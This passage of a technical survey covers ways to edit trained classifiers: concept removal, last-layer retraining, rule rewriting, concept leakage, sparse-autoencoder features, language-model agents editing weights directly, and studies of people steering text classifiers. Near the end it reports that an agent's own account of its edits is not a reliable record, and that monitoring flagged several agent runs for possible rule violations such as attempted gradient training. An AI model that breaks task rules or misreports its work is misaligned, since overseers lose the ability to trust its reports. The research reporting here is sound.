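A more recent experiment had less favourable results for removal. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove misleading concepts from two kinds of model. One was a post-hoc bottleneck with roughly 10 to 30 concepts expressed in words. The other, PIP-Net, has 100 to 200 concepts learned as image patches, and people judged each from the ten patches that activated it most.

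Their main test was Waterbirds, an artificial collection in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions, so the researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They did the same for groups in MetaShift, the source of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' photographs:

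| Model and collection | Unedited | Concepts removed | Removed, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Removal alone worsened the post-hoc model's performance on both collections. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that with so few concepts, the model had relied mainly on the misleading ones, so removing them left it little useful information. Their edits were also broader, because they removed a concept for all classes at once, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed it from one class's score.

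Retraining on the same photographs then produced the same kind of substitution as in the keyboard example. The original post-hoc model had "forest" and "tree" among its five strongest concepts for landbirds. After concept removal and ordinary retraining, the top five included "bamboo" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

*CBDebug*, the researchers' own method, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It works in these steps:

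1. The program records how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts, such as "beach".
2. It makes a second copy of these records with the bird labels shuffled, which breaks the link between background and bird.
3. It trains a small classifier to tell the two copies apart. If η is the estimated probability that an image's combination of label and background comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets the training weight η/(1 − η). A waterbird on a beach counts for little, and a waterbird on grass for a lot.
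4. It mixes misleading material into the images with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water, and retrains the model.

This did better than removal or ordinary retraining in all four tests, although the post-hoc model's results on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. The person's judgment about a concept is still useful, but it takes effect through the training data, as in LIMEADE.

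The researchers also let a language model choose the concepts to remove. On photographs of celebrities, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% and lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. That may be a good trade-off, but the classifier now misclassifies many people it used to get right.

Some methods try to avoid retraining. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes a concept by estimating what the parameters would have been if the data had never included that concept's labels. But if the estimate were perfect, the edited model would match a retrained one, so it would also rely on "bamboo".

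### Retraining the final layer on balanced examples

If the person has examples in which the misleading cue doesn't help predict the class, they don't need to pick concepts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only the network's final layer. They train the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

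This can work only if the network has already learned to recognize the birds. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test photographs, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned useful features of the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The new final layer improved the worst group in all four collections they tested and lowered average accuracy in all four:

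| Collection | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relations between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs, or 5%, show a bird against the unexpected background. If accuracy on those rare combinations rose overall, accuracy on the common ones must have fallen by more than four points for the average to drop by 3.9 points. The old classifier would therefore make fewer mistakes in a place where waterbirds stay near water, although the new one is better for someone who has to recognize them anywhere.

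The loss of accuracy can be larger. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the final layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. In images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Adding ordinary photographs to the retraining set kept accuracy at 74.5%, with a slightly smaller shift towards shape.

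Wong and colleagues found a correction that had reversed an error instead of removing it. Developers had trained a toxic-comment classifier to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The researchers gave it a sparse final layer and saw that it counted these words as strong evidence *against* toxicity. When they added "christianity" to toxic sentences that the sparse model had caught, it classified 74.4% of them as harmless. With its ordinary final layer, the classifier classified 62.2% of the same sentences as harmless.

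### Rewriting a rule inside the network

An edit to the final layer can only reweight what earlier layers have computed. If the network doesn't recognize a snow-covered road as a road, it may be better to edit an earlier layer. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) changes one layer so that it treats one concept as if it were another.

Their example starts with a photograph of a police van on a road and a copy in which they replaced the road with snow texture. They record the list of numbers that enters the chosen layer at the snowy patch (the key, k*) and the list that leaves the layer at the same patch in the original photograph (the value, v*). The edit should make the layer turn k* into v*, so that everything after it receives "road". For a linear layer with weights W, the new weights are

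$$W' = W + \Lambda u^\top, \qquad u = C^{-1}d$$

Here d is the main direction of the snow keys, and C summarizes how the layer's other inputs usually vary. The program searches for the list of numbers Λ that brings the layer's output closest to v*. For any input k, the output changes by Λ(u · k), so the edit doesn't affect inputs where u · k is zero. Dividing by C makes the change smaller along directions that the network uses for many other things.

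The edit used only one artificial example, of a police van, and no class labels, but it reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. A similar edit made CLIP treat the written word "iPod" as a blank area. It corrected every error in a test where the researchers had stuck that word on household objects and CLIP had labelled them iPods.

To check whether editing did any damage, the researchers tested the classifier on 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct predictions. In a larger set of artificial tests, with changes such as wooden wheels, they accepted only edits that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, or 125 additional errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Within that limit, edits using three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more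 than 20 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on the same few examples helped the class they came from but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. This seems to conflict with the post-hoc bottleneck study, where fine-tuning clearly beat the edits, but the difference probably comes from the data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs from the test setting, while nothing in training on a single van pushes the classifier to treat snow differently in pictures of other vehicles.

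The edit can still be wrong for some classes. For example, snow may be important evidence for a ski slope, and Santurkar and colleagues leave the person to decide whether the network should ignore it.

### When a concept contains more than its name

The main objection to editing through concepts is that a concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that contained no fours or fives. A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two predicted values. The true answers for both concepts were always "no", so the second model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69%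 of the time.

The second model could predict whether a digit was odd or even because the first model's outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probability of "is a four" contains some information about the shape of every digit. This leakage occurred even though the first model wasn't trained on the odd-or-even task, so training the two models separately doesn't prevent it.

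With joint training, a concept's output carries even more information about things other than that concept. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had outputs for only two. A model given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its outputs for the two concepts also carried information about the third.

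This means that changing a concept's weight may change the effect of something the concept's name doesn't describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". An analyst who thinks that age matters would keep "young" and unknowingly keep the team name as well, while removing "young" would remove both. The analyst couldn't detect this leakage from the model's accuracy, since leakage doesn't lower it.

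Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces the problem, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the data. Another response is to measure the leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one score for how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and a second for how much more it reveals about another concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four kinds of bottleneck. The first score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one, and only 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't mean that editing the concepts will change the predictions as intended.

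*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model with no concept for "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles unless that information reaches it some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such leakage benign if the model still responds correctly when someone supplies the right concept values. The paper proposes training models to do this by penalizing wrong answers they give after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

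The argument is convincing for a radiologist who corrects values one patient at a time, but less so for an analyst who edits weights. A bird classifier could respond perfectly when someone corrects its "wing colour" value, but the background could still affect that value in the thousands of photographs that nobody corrects. The analyst can test for this by changing the input, as Wong and colleagues did when they added a word to toxic sentences. If removing the concept "cat" made the keyboard classifier ignore cats, pasting a cat into a photograph should barely change its keyboard score.

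### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Newer methods search for editable features without a prepared list of concepts. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's internal values from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. People can look at the images that activate a feature and try to name it. To steer the classifier, a program sets that feature to zero and passes the rebuilt values to the remaining layers.

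*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features automatically. The program divides the training images into those with a misleading cue and those without it, and selects every feature j for which

$$\text{average}_{\text{with cue}}(f_j) > \text{average}_{\text{without cue}}(f_j) + \tau$$

A low threshold τ can remove useful features. If most waterbirds appear against water, for example, a feature for webbed feet will also be more active in images with water, and could be removed along with the features for water. The paper tries many thresholds for each layer and chooses among them to improve performance on the worst group without reducing it too much on the others.

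Removing a single feature may sometimes be enough to correct a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti. For each class, the researchers traced the prediction for one image back to its strongest features and removed the one that represented the cue. This reduced the network's reliance on the cue across other images of the class nearly as well as SpuFix, an existing correction method. Overall accuracy fell only a little, though a large loss in one class could have little effect on that figure.

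As with concepts, a feature's name may not match what the feature responds to. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the features of an aircraft classifier mattered to its predictions by blurring the parts of the image where they were active. This weakened the prediction more than blurring random parts did. But some features may respond to several things, or match only part of what a person would call a wing or an engine. The evidence for one aircraft is also spread over many features and places in the image. Setting a feature labelled "engine" to zero could therefore remove something besides engines and leave much of the evidence about engines in place.

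## Weight edits written by language-model agents

People need features with readable names to edit a network because they can't make sense of thousands of unnamed numbers. In 2026 researchers began giving this work to language-model agents, which can work on the numbers directly. An agent is a language model that calls tools repeatedly and chooses each call based on earlier results. In place of a human analyst, the agent inspects a trained network, decides which weights to change, overwrites them and tests the result, all without gradient training.

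Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named this practice weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the 17,253 weights of a small network, and it correctly named the game the network played. Astra also raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the eight experiments differ in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

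Astra's edit improved Qwen's maths by making the model less likely to repeat the same few lines until it hit the length limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of Qwen's answers hit the limit before the edit and 33% did afterwards. Astra could not meaningfully improve the maths of another small model that rarely gets stuck this way. Barry also made the same repair with linear programming, a standard optimization method. This changed an eighth as many weights and took a couple of runs of about a minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra's search.

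### Three kinds of request

Ropinski and Kranz brought the practice to image classifiers and measured side effects as well as success. Five language models made more than 2,600 scored edits, and the main results concern Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each edit started with a fresh agent and one of three requests:

- **Relabel a concept.** The agent moves one bird species from "landbird" to "waterbird", for example. The network may have been right before, but the user now wants a different answer.
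- **Fix a confusion.** The network often mistakes one class for one other class, and the agent has to stop this.
- **Fix a subgroup.** The network misclassifies one class in one kind of picture, such as sketches.

The agent receives a few support images with the class they should get, five for relabelling and eight for the other two requests. It also receives 64 reference images with the network's current predictions, which it should not change. Some of those predictions may be wrong, so an edit that corrected one would look like damage.

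The agent has access only to the network's responses to the images, not the images themselves, and its instructions don't name the classes. It can compare how strongly each feature responds to the support images and to the reference images, or measure how much each feature contributes to the margin between two classes.

Ropinski and Kranz limited each agent to 20 runs of the network on these images, 30 readings of up to 512 values each, and eight edits. Each edit could change up to 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the final layer of any network in the study. The agent could undo an edit, but it still counted toward the eight. The reading limit kept the agent from copying the network and training it elsewhere.

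### The rank-one edit

Although the agents could change any part of the network, they nearly always chose the final layer. Astra changed its weights in 291 of 292 edits and Opus in 296 of 308. Opus's typical edit has the form

$$W' = W + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^\top$$

Here t is the class the classifier should predict and y is the class it predicts now. The vector e_t has a 1 in the position of class t and zeros elsewhere, so the edit adds βd to the row of t and subtracts it from the row of y. The edit is called rank-one because it changes each row by a multiple of the same vector, d.

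The agent chooses d by looking for features that are much more active on the support images than on the reference images. It then adjusts the step size β until the support images flip. Ropinski and Kranz wrote down a simple rule that imitates this. Set d to 1 for the eight features with the largest difference and to 0 for the rest, and let μ_S be the average feature list of the support images. If the wrong class leads by m_S on these images on average, the smallest step that puts the right class ahead by 1 is

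$$\beta = \frac{m_S + 1}{2\,\mu_S \cdot d}$$

Take an invented network that labels brown sheep "horse". To keep the numbers small, only two features, A and B, stand out on the support images, with averages of 0.8 and 0.7. The horse leads by 0.5 on average, so β = 1.5 / (2 × 1.5) = 0.5. For every image, the edit raises the sheep score by half of A + B and lowers the horse score by the same amount:

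| New photograph | A + B | Horse score | Sheep score | Goat score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown sheep | 1.3 | 2.00 → 1.35 | 1.40 → 2.05 | 1.00 | fixed |
| brown goat | 0.9 | 0.90 → 0.45 | 1.50 → 1.95 | 1.80 | broken |
| bay horse | 0.4 | 2.60 → 2.40 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.50 | still right |

The request concerned only sheep and horses, and the edit left the goat row unchanged. The goat photograph's label still changed to sheep, because the larger weights in the sheep row raise the sheep score of any image that activates A and B.

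An agent would notice this only if the reference images included something similar to the goat. On two of the three standard networks with a confusion to fix, Opus's edits broke 1.4% of the correct predictions outside the target group. If an edit breaks 1.4% of predictions at random, about 40% of 64-image samples will contain no broken predictions.

### Success, side effects and accuracy

The researchers scored each edit on held-out images by subtracting its side effect from its success. For the two kinds of fix, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects, and the side effect is the share of correct predictions that it breaks. For relabelling, success is the share of images of the concept that move to the new class, and the side effect is the share of all other images whose prediction changes. On networks with standard training, Astra's average net score was 0.63 and Opus's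 was 0.60.

Opus's results on five of the nine standard settings show how much the requests differed. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, which this study groups into 20 larger ones. Entity-30 is a 30-class subset of ImageNet, and PACS contains several kinds of picture, including sketches.

| Request | Success | Side effect | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a bird species, Waterbirds | 51% | 10.1% | −5.1 points |
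| Relabel a class, CIFAR-100 | 71% | 3.5% | −2.8 points |
| Fix a confusion, CIFAR-100 | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 points |
| Fix a confusion, Entity-30 | 45% | 1.4% | −1.0 points |
| Fix sketches of one class, PACS | 78% | 5.7% | −3.4 points |

Some loss of accuracy is intentional when relabelling a class, because the test still uses the old labels and counts each successfully moved image as an error. This accounts for at most one of the 2.8 points lost, since each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes makes up 1% of the test images.

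This excuse doesn't apply to the fixes, because each successful fix adds a correct prediction. Yet Opus's fixes lowered average accuracy in every setting and with every training method that Ropinski and Kranz tried. They broke more predictions than they corrected, because the targeted errors are only a small part of the test set.

Both agents gained most of their final net score from their first edit, which also lowered accuracy the most, by about 10 points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered a substantial part of this loss, and accuracy ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited network.

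Astra would have had a higher net score if it had stopped after its first edit. On standard networks, its average net score fell from 0.69 to 0.63 as it gave up some success to reduce side effects. Someone who cared about all the network's predictions would probably prefer the later version.

Weaker agents were less able to repair the damage their edits caused. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model, left the weights unchanged in 135 of 251 attempts, but its edited networks still ended 10 to 18 points less accurate on average. Networks edited by GLM-5.3-Flash lost 4 to 12 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched the two leading agents' net scores in many settings, but its networks lost 5 to 6 points.

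### Training a network to be easy to edit

Ropinski and Kranz also asked whether training could prepare a network for such edits. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, rehearses edits while the network is still learning:

1. The program picks a concept and a new class for it, takes four support images and computes a rank-one edit from them.
2. It applies the edit to a temporary copy of the final layer.
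3. It tests whether four other images of the concept move to the new class and whether images of other concepts keep their predictions.
4. It adjusts all the network's weights to reduce any failures, then discards the temporary copy.

The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_e\, \mathbb{E}_Q\, \mathrm{CE}(W'f(x) + b,\, t) + \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_R\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p'(x))$$

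The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is large when the edited layer fails to put the concept's other images, Q, in class t. The third measures how far the edit changes the predicted probabilities p on the reference images R. The two λ values weight the second and third terms. Because no rehearsed edit stays in the network, training can reduce these two terms only by arranging the features so that a small edit can pick out a concept.

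The researchers compared this with two older methods. Label smoothing trains a network to give less extreme scores, and Editable Neural Networks rehearse gradient steps instead of the agents' usual edits. The average net scores were:

| Training | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 |

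The gain over standard training is fairly well supported, but the lead over Editable Neural Networks is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from networks that had been hard to edit. Opus's score for relabelling birds with a vision transformer, a common type of image network, rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Preparation made almost no difference on average in the four of nine settings where standard networks were already easy to edit.

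The result looks less favourable when success and side effects are averaged separately over Opus's nine settings. Edit-Ready Training raised average success from 64% to 78%, but it also raised the average side effect from 4.3% to 5.7% and the average loss of accuracy from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Networks with similar net scores can differ greatly in accuracy. In the sketch-correction task with a vision transformer, Opus scored 0.81 on the standard network and 0.80 on the prepared one. The prepared network began 5 points less accurate and lost more accuracy in the edit, ending at 78.4% compared with 85.9% for the standard network. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the prepared networks were more accurate both before and after the edit.

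The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of its side effects. On one Waterbirds network, Opus's changes to the final layer were about five times smaller after Edit-Ready Training than after standard training, but the side effects were about the same, at 10.7% and 10.1%.

### Repairing a network that used to work

Agents caused far less damage when they had to undo a known kind of corruption. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied faults that can arise when someone moves a vision model to a new system. The new system might supply the colours in reverse order, or the file converter might flip the network's image filters. The network still gives plausible answers but makes more mistakes.

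The researchers planted such faults in four public models. Two were classifiers, one labelled every pixel of an image, and one found objects and drew boxes around them. An Opus 5.5 agent received the weights, a few hundred labelled images and 50 runs of the network. Except in the first round, it didn't know whether anything was wrong. Li and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance it restored:

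$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

A recovery of at least 0.8 counted as a repair. In 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulted models and edited none of the 21 healthy ones. No edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points, while fine-tuning all the weights of the healthy classifiers lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points. However, 21 healthy models are too few to rule out occasional false alarms. An agent that wrongly edited one healthy model in eight would still make no mistakes in 21 independent runs about 6% of the time.

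The agent's success depended on having a record of how the network normally behaves. Many image networks contain normalization layers that store the average and spread of their inputs during training. The agent could compare these with current values and look for the first layer where they differed. The vision transformer has no such record, and the agent sometimes reported no fault when there was one. When given a record, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulted transformers instead of 4, and it no longer missed any faults.

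Sometimes the agents could find the fault by examining the weights. In the object detector, the researchers had added 6 to the constant for "background", which made the network miss objects. Ordinary training changes the constants of such a classifier by amounts that sum to zero, so if they start near zero, their total should stay near zero. Two of the three agents found a total of 6.03, traced it to the background constant and subtracted it, without needing any labels.

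The agent made a successful repair in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where the diagnosis was wrong. It also tended to stop too early. When one fault had shuffled a layer's inputs and another had flipped a single filter, it never found the flipped filter in 12 attempts. After it had fixed the larger fault, the remaining loss looked like noise.

### Whether the job needs an agent

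After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script that tests a fixed list of possible faults and keeps any correction that improves results on both halves of the labelled images. It repaired 30 of 48 faulted models, compared with the agent's 33, and also left healthy models unchanged. The comparison favours the script, because they wrote it knowing the faults and the agent's solutions. Still, it shows that looking for faults already on a list doesn't require an agent.

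The researchers then invented five new kinds of fault, such as reversing the sign of a layer's weights or exchanging three pairs of classes in the final layer. The agent repaired all 15 affected models, while the unchanged script repaired 4. This comparison favours the agent, since the researchers picked faults that the script didn't cover, and five more tests would have covered them. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to think of those tests in advance. An organization that repairs many models could use an agent to discover a new fault and then add a test for it to its script.

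### Corruption and learned errors

Opus did almost no damage in Li and colleagues' study but lowered accuracy in Ropinski and Kranz's. The agents' different tools and amounts of data may explain part of this difference. The tasks also differed in a more basic way.

A corrupted network can be repaired by restoring an earlier, better version. For example, if a converter swaps the rows for "cat" and "dog", swapping them back restores every prediction. A network that learned to confuse brown sheep with horses has no earlier version that told them apart. If photographs of the two activate much the same features, an edit that improves predictions for one makes them worse for the other.

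Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, states a limit on edits to a linear layer when the earlier layers stay fixed. Let Φ contain the features of every image, one row per image, and let Y* contain the scores that the user wants. The smallest squared error that any edit can achieve is

$$\min_{\Delta W,\, \Delta b} \lVert \Phi (W + \Delta W)^\top + \mathbf{1}(b + \Delta b)^\top - Y^* \rVert^2 = \lVert (I - \Pi)\, Y^* \rVert^2$$

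where ΠY* is the closest that a linear layer can come to Y* using these features, and **1** is a column of ones that adds the constants to every row. For exchanged rows in the final layer, the right side is zero, because the original layer produced the desired scores from the same features. For a learned error it may be large, whichever weights the agent picks. The limit concerns exact scores, so an edit that misses them may still put the right class first.

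The repair of Qwen's repetition falls in between. Nobody had corrupted the model, but it could already solve many of the problems once it stopped repeating itself. It would be useful if agents could tell a blocked ability like this from a missing one before editing. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested this by mixing impossible requests with merely difficult ones. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

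Agents also struggle to write weights from scratch for tasks that a network would normally learn from examples. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) calls the game-playing networks that agents write "programs in disguise". Two models could translate one of these networks back into ordinary code that played exactly the same games. Nobody has a short program for recognizing handwritten digits, and on that task the agent's network did worse than a simple classifier that compares each image with a template.

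### When the agent's explanation comes from memory

When an agent explains its edit in words, the explanation may describe a familiar dataset instead of the network it was given, so it may not solve the problem of unnamed features. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as plain text, without tools or any way to run the networks.

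Opus examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with ten classes. It found that the rows of the final layer form two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals, and it named the dataset correctly. Ahmed then reordered the classes, putting the vehicles in positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the vehicle group in its new positions but named the classes by the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly, and mistook the truck for a horse.

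Opus made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It noticed that a "dark green" feature favoured one class and called that class "frog", but the class was trees. It was 70% confident that the network classified animal photographs.

Most of these tests were single runs, and Ahmed didn't study editing. A person couldn't trace 125,000 weights by hand either, so an agent with tools might do better. The agents in the two editing studies had less need to remember anything. Ropinski and Kranz's agents could work from the support images without knowing the class names. Li and colleagues repeated some tests on an unpublished model that had been further trained from a public one. They had shuffled the unpublished model's internal channels, and the agent still repaired 8 of 9 faults. An edit can therefore work even if the agent explains it wrongly, and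 a convincing explanation isn't evidence that the edit works.

### What a reviewer would need to see

The most useful evidence is a count of fixed and broken predictions for each class, on held-out images that the agent never used. Results on the agent's own test images can be badly misleading. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the agent Astra edit two language models in 16 runs. One edit gained 17 points on the medical questions used during editing but only 0.2 points on held-out ones, though the held-out questions also seem to have been harder. Astra rejected that edit and kept the original weights in six of the 16 runs.

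The reviewer should also ask to see more than one attempt at the same request. In three of Hu and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to improve the same model's maths, and the gains were 29, 5 and 27 points. The best run changed 1,023 numbers and the worst changed more than a million. If someone submits the best of several attempts, the reviewer needs to know how many there were and whether the held-out data was used to choose it.

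An agent's own report isn't a reliable record of what it did, so WeightBench calculates scores from a log of every run of the network. The log's entries are linked so that later tampering would show. Automatic checks flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs for possible rule violations, such as attempts at gradient training. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs when Marasini and colleagues published their results, so some may be false alarms.

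A limit on how much an edit may lower performance on other data should be set before the agent starts. Yao's program, which edits weights without a language model, keeps a change only if it raises performance on validation data by at least a fixed minimum and lowers performance on a separate dataset by no more than a fixed maximum. Otherwise it restores the old weights. An agent's edits could go through the same check.

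The reviewer would also want to know how well a simpler method handles the same request. On standard Waterbirds networks, six scripted edits averaged a net score of 0.36, close to Astra's 0.40 and Opus's 0.41. On CIFAR-100, the scripts averaged less than 0.40, while the agents reached 0.64 and 0.68. These averages don't show how well the best script did. Retraining the final layer is another obvious comparison when there are enough labelled examples.

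Reading the changed weights may help a reviewer if there are few of them. Opus changed a median of 27, so a reviewer could look at the images that most activate the features involved and check whether those images match the agent's explanation. This is impractical when Astra rewrites the whole final layer, as it did in 62 of 292 edits.

An agent's conclusion that a network has no fault also needs to be checked. All 12 faults that Li and colleagues' agent missed were in networks without a trustworthy record of normal behaviour. If the original model is still available, the reviewer can find most conversion errors without an agent by comparing its weights and outputs with those of the suspect copy.

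## What studies with people show about steering

People who edit a text classifier know what its features mean, because the features are words. This should give them an advantage over the agents that edited image networks, which usually didn't know what a feature meant. Several experiments have tested this by letting people edit a classifier and then measuring its accuracy on examples the people hadn't seen.

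### Deleting words from a film-review classifier

For *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) recruited 25 students and researchers with some machine-learning experience. Each worked on a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its roughly 6,460 features were single words and phrases of two or three words.

The program showed the participant 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, and asked whether each was relevant. If the participant said no, the program deleted the word and retrained the classifier. It displayed each word with ten snippets from reviews that used it and the classifier's F1 scores with and without the word, measured on a development set of 100 other reviews. The test set was a further 2,500 reviews.

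| | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The scores on the screen rose by 4 points, while the score on new reviews fell by 1.1 points. The fall may have been due to chance, since Wu and colleagues report that it was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). But an ordinary t-test using the mean and standard deviation they give for the 25 participants would give p ≈ 0.008, which is hard to reconcile with their result. Either way, participants spent about 17 minutes on the task and on average did not improve the classifier. Some did improve it, but the researchers found nothing these participants had done differently.

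A separate experiment with 100 crowd workers examined how people make such decisions. Here the researchers invented the F1 scores, so that they could make a score contradict a word. For example, the screen gave a score of 52 for a classifier with "amazing" and 94 for one without it. From the answers, Wu and colleagues estimated the log odds that a person keeps a word:

$$-1.301 + 1.061\,\Delta S + 3.464\,|P| - 0.621\,\Delta S\,|P|$$

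ΔS is the displayed gain from keeping the word, and |P| is how strongly positive or negative the word is according to a dictionary. Both are rescaled so they can be compared. |P| counted about three times as much as ΔS.

The practitioners in the main experiment decided in much the same way. They deleted 28.3 words on average, but the displayed scores favoured deletion for only 14.2 of those. The scores favoured deletion for 25.8 of the 56 words, so deleting 28.3 words at random would have included about 13 of those. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the development and test results to overfitting. Since people's decisions matched the scores so little overall, they may have followed the scores mainly when the difference was large.

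### How a hundred reviews can mislead

A small development set can easily make a useful word look harmful. Suppose a word decides the prediction in 3% of reviews and makes it right in 60% of those cases. Among 100 development reviews, it decides about three predictions, and there is a 35% chance that it gets most of them wrong. Deleting the word would then raise the displayed score, so someone who trusted the score would delete a useful word. Among 2,500 reviews, the word would decide about 75 predictions, and the chance of getting most of them wrong would be only about 4%.

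The displayed differences averaged 0.04 to 0.05, which is a lot for one word among thousands. Some of each difference may have come from randomness in retraining the classifier, a random forest, rather than from the word.

Knowing what words mean should protect people from such accidents, but this interface made little use of that knowledge. Judging "awful" relevant changed nothing, because the classifier was already using it. Only deletions had any effect, and the program had picked all 56 words because they were informative in the training reviews. The classifier also kept longer phrases that contained a deleted word, so the word could still have some influence.

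### Simulated users

Real participants get tired, so Wu and colleagues also simulated users who kept editing until they had rejected 1,000 changes in a row. Some followed only the development score, some followed only the word's sentiment, and others combined the two in the proportions estimated from the practitioners.

The simulated users also edited in three different ways. Some deleted words, and some replaced a word with longer phrases, such as "destroy" with "destroy the movie". Others took the worst errors one at a time and changed features until the program classified that document correctly. The researchers combined these options with three collections of texts, three amounts of data, three kinds of classifier and four strengths of regularization, and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs.

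None of the decision rules or ways of editing reliably changed the average test score. The users who followed sentiment largely ignored the development scores and still did no better, so overfitting to those scores can't be the whole explanation.

Editing helped slightly on average with 500 labelled examples, four fifths of them used for training. It made no clear difference with 1,000 and did slight harm with 5,000. Editing also looked helpful under very strong regularization, but only because the classifier started out poor, and it was still poor after editing.

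Wu and colleagues tested one kind of edit on simple two-class problems, and they don't conclude that steering is useless. Their participants couldn't see how the classifier used each word. The participants also had no stake in the result, which may be why they paid so little attention to the score.

### Pointing out the words that matter

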